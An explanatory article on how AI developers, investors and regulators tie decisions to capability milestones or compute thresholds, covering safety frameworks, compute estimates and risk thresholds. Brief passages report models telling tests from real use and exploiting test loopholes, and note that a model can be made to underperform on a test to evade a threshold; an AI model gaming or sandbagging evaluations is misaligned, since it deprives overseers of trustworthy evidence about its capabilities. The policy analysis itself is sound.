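# Capability milestones as triggers for AI funding and policy decisions

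## What is a capability trigger?

A capability trigger is a rule that ties a decision to what an AI system can do. An AI company might use one to decide when a model needs stronger protections before release, an investor to decide when to pay the next part of an investment, and a legislature to decide when a legal duty begins. The main alternative is to tie decisions to the resources used to build a model, usually computing power or money. Capability triggers entered AI policy in 2023 as voluntary promises by developers, and some jurisdictions have since started to write parts of them into law.

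### One trigger and its five elements

One of the more complete examples is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Roughly, one rule in OpenAI's framework is that if a model can break into well-defended computer systems with nobody guiding it, OpenAI halts further development until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs. The rule has five elements: a capability, a threshold, a test, someone who decides and a response.

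The capability here is skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI tracks it because the company can name a causal path from that skill to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the skill, and the harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

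The threshold sets how much skill is enough. OpenAI set two thresholds, High and the more advanced Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

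The test provides evidence of whether a model has crossed the line. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed it. It can then order slower work, such as attacks led by human experts or trials by outside organizations. Testers try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by using a version that seldom refuses dangerous requests and giving it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

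Whether a trigger has fired depends on OpenAI's judgment as well as the score. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results, weighs how far to trust them and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore makes the decision even though it would bear the consequences of the trigger firing.

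The response depends on which threshold a model reaches. For a High model, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse in place before release. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for those safeguards in 2025, so its stated response was to halt development.

A policy can have some of these elements and still contain no trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber rules of three leading developers and found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had named the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test its models for hacking skill, but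 the policy examined in the paper did not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

### Milestones, tests and compute

A capability milestone is a specified AI ability that someone has chosen in advance as a marker of progress or danger. It becomes a capability threshold when a policy, contract or law requires something to change once a system reaches it. The trigger is the rule that links the threshold to the response. For example, gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is a milestone, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that leading systems reached it in 2025. It would also have been a threshold if a contract had released money when they reached it.

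A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it is easy to repeat and to use for comparing models. A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do, including benchmarks, expert-led trials and studies of people using the model. The difference matters because a benchmark score often doesn't show whether a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains a good example. The company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. But the Critical threshold is about flaws that nobody has found yet, and OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a second benchmark from 20 newer flaws and had experts test the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra discovered unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI drew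 on all of these results to conclude that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion steps, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A compute threshold is a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, and applying it doesn't require testing the finished model.

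### Funding, deployment and regulation

Suppose an investor promises a developer $100 million, pays half on signing, and holds back the rest until the developer's system can fix an agreed share of real software faults unaided. Each instalment is called a tranche, and the second depends on a capability trigger. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI contained a better-known but much vaguer condition of a similar kind, which tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

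A deployment trigger determines when a developer can release a model. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model can give a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI does not release it until the safeguards against misuse meet a set standard.

A legislature can set the threshold itself, for example, by forbidding anyone to publish a model that can coach a novice through building such a weapon. It can also require developers to set their own thresholds and keep to them. Current law is closer to the second approach. Anterola and colleagues name the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that have begun to require safety frameworks.

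A developer wants its model to pass a test that releases a tranche of funding, but saves time and money if the model falls short of a safety trigger. The same test with the same pass mark will therefore attract exaggeration when it is used to release funding and understatement when it is used as a safety trigger.

### Where the idea came from

The modern form dates from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. METR's list of what a good policy needs overlaps heavily with the five elements above but adds accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to check that the developer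 is keeping its word. A trigger with all five elements can still fail without it. METR also said that it did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks and did not intend them to replace regulation.

METR had been consulting with several parties on the idea, and Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's essay came out. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December.

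Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when sixteen companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached one.

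At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found that company thresholds still differed in scope, precision and the risks they addressed. They also cite METR's count of twelve published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

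Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest early explanation of the general form. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the 2023 proposal, and he credits the term "if-then commitment" to another paper. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to get them ready.

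Karnofsky's worked example shows how much detail the formula needs. X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the paper's notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. Under Y, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model. Karnofsky pointed out that Google DeepMind's framework at the time had an X of this sort but no fixed Y, because the company would choose protections case by case.

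### The bargain and what it assumes

A developer could in principle put Y in place today, but Karnofsky would wait until a model has X, mostly because Y would be so burdensome. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything. The developer would also need serious security, because anyone who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could remove the refusals. That is a lot to require for a model that could not help a weapon-maker much, and he thought even the best models of 2024 probably could not.

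The conditional form also lets people who disagree about the future support the same commitments. Protections will come soon if dangerous capabilities do, and if those capabilities never arrive, there will be little to pay for beyond testing. METR had made the same case a year earlier. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) treats this as a partial escape from forecasting, since the commitments fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. "Partial" seems right, because somebody still has to guess which capabilities will matter, and Karnofsky conceded that nobody may have thought of the most important risks yet.

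Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A capability trigger is a compromise between acting early and waiting. It postpones the burden of protective measures until there is evidence they are needed, and developers agree in advance what they will do when that evidence appears. As an essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes the arrangement, no rules take effect until a model shows a dangerous capability, and until then companies only have to have a plan and test their models regularly.

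All of this assumes that the evidence will arrive in time and that people will recognise it. The Transformer essay argues for passing the legal framework first, because legislators who start work only after a model has crossed the line could then need another 24 months. Companies can move faster, but they can also be late. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

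Recognising when a model has reached a capability level may be the harder part. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) says these policies use capability levels as a proxy for risk, so even a perfect test of capability would measure danger only indirectly. Pistillo also collects complaints that the levels are too loosely worded for observers to agree on when a model has reached one. METR originally claimed that development would halt where the danger was real and continue where it was not, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The tests are far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues reported that, by 2026, reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that has memorised similar tasks can also look more capable than it is.

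Karnofsky doubted that anyone would ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, and much of the evidence so far has been a failure to rule one out. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra took the same form. A trigger based on "cannot rule out" requires far less evidence than one based on a demonstrated capability. If a policy doesn't specify which standard applies, whoever interprets the test results has to decide.

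## Why not set the trigger by computing power?

If the trigger is an amount of compute, a developer can calculate it with one multiplication, which avoids arguments over whether a test has ruled out a capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. Heim and Koessler wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, soon after thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP had entered EU and US rules. They claim only that regulators need a way to pick out the few models worth examining closely, and that nothing else does this as easily or as early.

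### Counting the arithmetic

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the work per parameter per token: about two operations to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about

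C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts the model above a 10^25 threshold and below a 10^26 threshold, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

A developer knows both numbers before it starts training, because it has to reserve and pay for thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore require the developer to protect the model against theft during training. A capability test comes too late for that, and Heim and Koessler thought capability forecasts were too unreliable to use instead.

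Outsiders can check the calculation using the number of chips and how long they run. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training the model above would take 19,000 of these chips ten weeks at that speed, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. The cloud company that rents them out can confirm a job of that size without seeing the model's design or data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that shares a title and an author with the 2024 paper, lists agreement between the two calculations as one way to verify what a developer declares.

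A developer might not declare a training run. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this is very unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of getting caught. This assumption is reasonable for companies but weaker for states.

Scaling laws link compute to capability. A model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could use this to predict roughly what kind of advance a planned training run would bring, and prepare for it. Scaling laws also make a compute threshold hard to evade, because with a given algorithm, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. A developer can evade a capability threshold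 without weakening its model by making it do badly on the test.

Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out most startups and universities. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists this as an advantage, because it exempts small developers automatically.

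Even so, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss (a model's prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, and each step weakens the link. If each of these correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. The problem is worse for specialised biology tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. These need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and their abilities depend much more on things like the quality of their data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools at all.

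### How fast a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, it falls tenfold in about 3.3h months. One familiar estimate of h, by the research group Epoch AI, is eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* still quoted it in February 2026. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 27 months.

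The best current estimate is much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the compute needed falls from 10^26 to 10^25 in 12 months, while the 80% range gives about 7 to 40 months. Ho says his estimate might change from one day to the next. Developers rarely publish their compute, so everyone is fitting trends to a small number of models.

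Other estimates are both lower and higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, at which the same drift would take about 15 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, implies under 7 months, but its estimate depends on subjective weights for the trends at different capability levels. Ho reports that the analyst who made that estimate has an overall guess of twentyfold a year.

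The drift may also be slower for small developers than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a developer with a small budget would get less than the full benefit, and some of the measured progress would stop if training runs stopped growing. This evidence is thin, though, because the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

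Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Combined with Ho's tenfold figure, this means a capability that first cost $70 million to reach would cost under $5 million a year later and about $300,000 the year after that. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering a training threshold as these costs fall, and that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

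There is also a case for raising the threshold. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer remarkable. No developer had officially reported a training run above 10^26 FLOP by July 2024, but the largest runs had probably passed that level a year later.

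A regulator has to decide what a computing-power threshold is for before it can sensibly choose the number. It should raise the threshold about fivefold a year if it wants to watch the most advanced models, but lower it about tenfold a year if it wants to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. Starting from 10^26, the two thresholds would be 5 × 10^26 and 10^25 after one year, a fiftyfold difference.

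Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold stays at the same level of ability even as models need less compute to reach it. It may still need to move because, as Heim and Koessler point out, the same capability can become less dangerous as society's defences improve.

### More capability without a bigger training run

Regulators could deal with drift by changing the compute threshold from time to time, but that would not be enough, because the relationship between training compute and capability has itself changed since 2024.

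In 2025, Epoch AI and contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compared two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o was a conventional language model. OpenAI probably built o1 from it by adding training in step-by-step reasoning and giving the model more time to work before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's original training. Epoch AI judged that using the same compute for more of the original kind of training would have made almost no difference.

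Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first of OpenAI's main GPT models to use less total training compute than its predecessor. It still did better at useful tasks such as coding and search. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. Reasoning techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. A regulatory threshold set between the compute used for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have applied to GPT-4.5, the older and generally weaker model, but not to GPT-5.

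People can also get more out of a model after training by having it attempt a problem many times, letting it reason for longer, or connecting it to software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference when it is used. The hundredfold difference is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it is well supported that these methods can improve a model without more training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, on the same training.

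This undermines compute thresholds less if reasoning training was a one-off gain. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every few months in 2025. Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year, because reasoning would soon take up much of the total compute budget. Developers would then need larger runs again. Epoch AI's trend data from November 2026 still show training compute growing fivefold a year, though that is an average since 2020 and could hide a slower period.

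Compute therefore still matters, but the capability that a given amount of compute yields changed suddenly. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Shortly before those first models appeared, Heim and Koessler wrote that they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

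### Repairing the line

Regulators could count more kinds of compute. Heim and Koessler counted only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% and developers would have had to measure it again for every new version. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended a broader rule that includes reasoning training. It counts all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies.

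Computation that shapes a model indirectly is harder to deal with. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text that a stronger model had written, and producing that text used about a quarter of its pre-training compute. In a related method called distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute. A capable student can fall far below the compute threshold if its teacher's training isn't counted, but counting that training can put a modest student of a very large teacher above the threshold.

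*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists further questions, such as whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it, and what to do about models that continue to learn after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but they worry that legislators would have to settle each one in precise language while the methods keep changing, and that different US states would settle them differently.

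A treaty could set separate limits for different kinds of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, one of which prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP in total and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Four of the eight name a prohibited total, and these totals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of that thousandfold spread reflects different attitudes to risk, but it also suggests that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous.

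A more ambitious measure, "effective compute", multiplies training compute by the gains in efficiency since some reference point. In principle, it would correct for drift. But calculating those gains requires choosing a performance test, and a test of practical abilities brings back the difficulties of capability testing. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet.

A count that ends with training leaves out the computation used to run the model afterwards. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict that computation and finds that the technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and people who run models on their own hardware escape many of the controls that depend on a cloud provider.

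Regulators can also update a compute threshold, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) argues that any threshold should come with a mechanism for this. Heim and Koessler propose that US officials check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest model's compute.

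Erben and colleagues choose between the two aims by abandoning fixed levels of capability. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the cutoff regularly. That is a sensible way to look for new dangers, but another rule would have to cover older and smaller models with known dangers. This gap is large because Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

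### Compute as a first filter

No computing-power threshold would have included GPT-5 while excluding GPT-4.5. This matters much less if crossing the threshold only triggers a test.

Heim and Koessler therefore recommend a two-stage system. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards the model needs then depend on how the results compare with capability thresholds. Heim and Koessler reason that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that heavier ones should depend on better evidence. For example, a developer might have to guard a new model closely at first, but could relax those protections once tests showed it was harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment.

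Transformer's essay argues that the compute filter protects startups. Judging every model directly by its capabilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations, nearly all on models that nobody had reason to fear, and only the largest companies could afford them. The essay suggests setting the threshold above the compute used to train GPT-4 and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use. If models above the threshold turned out to be harmless, regulators could raise it.

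That example has turned out to be a poor one. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, so a line at ten times GPT-4's compute would have fitted the description. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models of the following two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's compute, so nobody would have had to test them. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary round of testing, but a model that the trigger misses never reaches the second stage. The line should therefore be low, even though it would then cover more developers.

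The essay also accepts a backstop from versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A model below the computing-power threshold would still count if its capabilities matched those of models above it. The essay calls this "a bit of a fudge", and I agree, because someone has to measure a model's capabilities to find out whether it needs testing. Public benchmarks might be good enough for that, since they would only be used to decide whether to examine the model more closely.

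### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would move the trigger from the model to the company that builds it. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such spending changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators without a technical background can understand it. The law would also no longer need to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

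A company-based rule can cover risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. The rule would also cover experiments, which a count of the final training run leaves out. According to Epoch AI, experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and the company spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year and $9 billion the next. OpenAI would therefore have been far above the rule's threshold whatever the size of GPT-5.

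A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They give more weight to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. The drift figures suggest this could happen quickly. At Ho's rate and current chip trends, a capability that first required a $1 billion training run would, a year later, require one costing under $70 million.

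Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a compromise in which a single model above 10^26 FLOP, or one that cost at least $100 million in compute, brings the whole company under the law. This approach still has the difficulties of counting compute, but it covers the company's other activities.

### Compute, spending and capability compared

| | Training compute | Company spending | Demonstrated capability |
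|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since the developer already has the figures | Low, though related companies complicate the accounts | High, since experts have to test the model |
| Timing | Known before training starts | Known before any particular model exists | Known only once there is a model to test |
| Accuracy | Crude, and worse since reasoning models arrived | Cruder for any one model, but covers risks from the company as a whole | Closest to the danger, though harm also depends on attackers and defences |
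| Ease of checking | Good, because chip records allow a second calculation | Good through audits, if the law defines AI research clearly | Poor, because outsiders need skill and access to the model |

Heim and Koessler rated the correlation with risk as "medium" for compute and "medium to high" for capability tests. That was before reasoning models appeared, and the gap is probably wider now. But they rated resistance to evasion as "high" for compute and only "low to medium" for capability tests.

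Capability is therefore the better basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but a poor basis for deciding who has to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to developers whose models have dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A threshold based on compute or spending avoids this problem because the duty to test begins before anyone knows the result. Either measure is much less useful to an investor deciding whether to release a tranche. The investor's money buys compute, so a payment tied to compute would reward the developer for spending the previous payment.

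## How is a milestone turned into a measurable threshold?

Two testers could examine the same model and disagree about whether it "can help a novice make a biological weapon." To make this milestone measurable, a company has to describe the harm, name the capability that would make it possible, choose tests and set the score that counts as reaching the threshold. It then adds a safety buffer so that it acts before a model becomes dangerous. An investor can follow the same steps, starting from a benefit rather than a harm.

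### From a harm to a test

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies most of these steps to the case of the novice weapon-maker. He starts with the harm: a chemical or biological attack could plausibly do trillions of dollars of damage, judging by estimates of the cost of COVID-19. Few people have the expertise to carry one out, and very few of those would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, using chat, pictures and video. A model that coached as well as an expert would make that coaching available to everyone with access to it.

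The capability is therefore coaching one person through the whole project, which is much harder than answering questions about biology. Karnofsky's earlier paper specified the person's education, time and money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also fixes the baseline, by having testers compare what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. If testers compared each model with the one before it instead, each increase might be small, and the danger could grow a great deal without any model crossing the threshold.

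The ideal test would give determined novices equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody could allow that experiment, so Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that someone could run in practice within a year or so. In this case, novices would attempt laboratory tasks about as difficult as the hardest parts of the real project, but with harmless materials.

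A limit eval is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use cheaper tests. A cheaper test is informative if a model that fails it would have no chance on the limit eval. For example, a model that can't answer written questions about a procedure is unlikely to coach someone through it, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model could do the coaching.

Tests that are easy to run worked well while models were failing them, but once models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show that they are below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive puzzles. The same could eventually happen to a limit eval. A model that passed one might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but no practical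 test could show that, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should then act as if the model may well have the capability.

### Setting the score with a risk threshold

Karnofsky would look for novices who succeed "a reasonably high percentage of the time". How high that percentage should be depends on how much risk people will accept, so no test can determine it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable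 below one in a million.

People ultimately care about risk, but estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable and map the steps that lead from a capability to harm. It would then set the capability threshold at the level where the risk becomes too high. Everyday decisions would depend mainly on capability tests. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way when they decide which safety measures are adequate.

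A simple version of the calculation for the novice weapon-maker is

R ≈ n × p × s

where R is the chance per year that the model's help leads to a catastrophe, n is the number of serious attempts per year, p is the extra chance of success that the model gives each attempt, and s is the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. Suppose a government will accept an R of 1%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With no safeguards, s is 1. If someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, n is 0.1, and the model becomes too dangerous when p reaches 10%. If someone tries every year, the limit for p is 1%. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would raise it to 10% again.

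Karnofsky suggested in an earlier paper that a "substantial chance" of success might be anything above 10%. On these assumptions, that threshold would be about right for one attempt a decade and ten times too lenient for one attempt a year. A company that publishes only a capability threshold doesn't reveal how many attempts it expects.

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a company with a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and that these should inform capability thresholds without determining them. Even a rough risk threshold would be useful, because a company that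 writes one down in advance can't easily decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

### Choosing which capabilities to track

By late 2024, three leading companies had published detailed thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky tried to supply the missing reasoning. He uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that would call for strong and possibly costly protections, and gives five criteria for a good one:

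- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause serious harm.
- The damage could be very large, with at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The protections are difficult to put in place. If they were easy, developers could adopt them immediately and wouldn't need a trigger.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
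- The capability might arrive relatively soon.

He proposes six candidates:

| Candidate capability | How someone could measure it |
|---|---|
| Coaching a novice through making and releasing a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Bringing a moderately funded state weapons programme up to the level of the top experts of 2023 | People with some training attempt harmless tasks that normally need a top expert |
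| Bringing a moderately funded state hacking programme up to the level of the best intelligence services | Security staff use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws much faster | Specialists use the model, and testers compare their rate of discovery with the usual one |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | A randomised trial compares the cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing |
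| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeding up AI progress | Testers compare the rate of progress with that of 2022–2024 |

The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for the test of state weapons programmes. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

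Karnofsky acknowledges that the case for these candidates is uneven. He based them on conversations with specialists and rough estimates of damage, and he thought the case was probably weaker for the two hacking capabilities than for some of the others. NotPetya, a 2017 attack built largely on two exploits, caused about $10 billion in damage, but annual damage from major attacks seemed to be falling, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Still, he was right to include capabilities that might arrive soon, since OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level for hacking less than two years later.

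### What company wordings leave open

Anyone applying OpenAI's High threshold for hacking has to decide which targets are "reasonably" well defended and how much easier hacking must become before a bottleneck counts as removed. The Critical threshold is harder to reach but in some ways easier to recognise, because testers can check whether a flaw was previously unknown, whether the exploit works and whether a human helped. They still have to judge how many systems count as "many" and which systems are well defended.

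Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The first biological one in its 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, covers a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats, compared with other means. The definition doesn't specify how much help is significant, how little the non-expert knows or what the other means are. Anthropic's 2025 policy described the attackers more specifically, as having a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year. But it also used the word "significantly", and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose an exact threshold. It instead kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would lead it to add safeguards.

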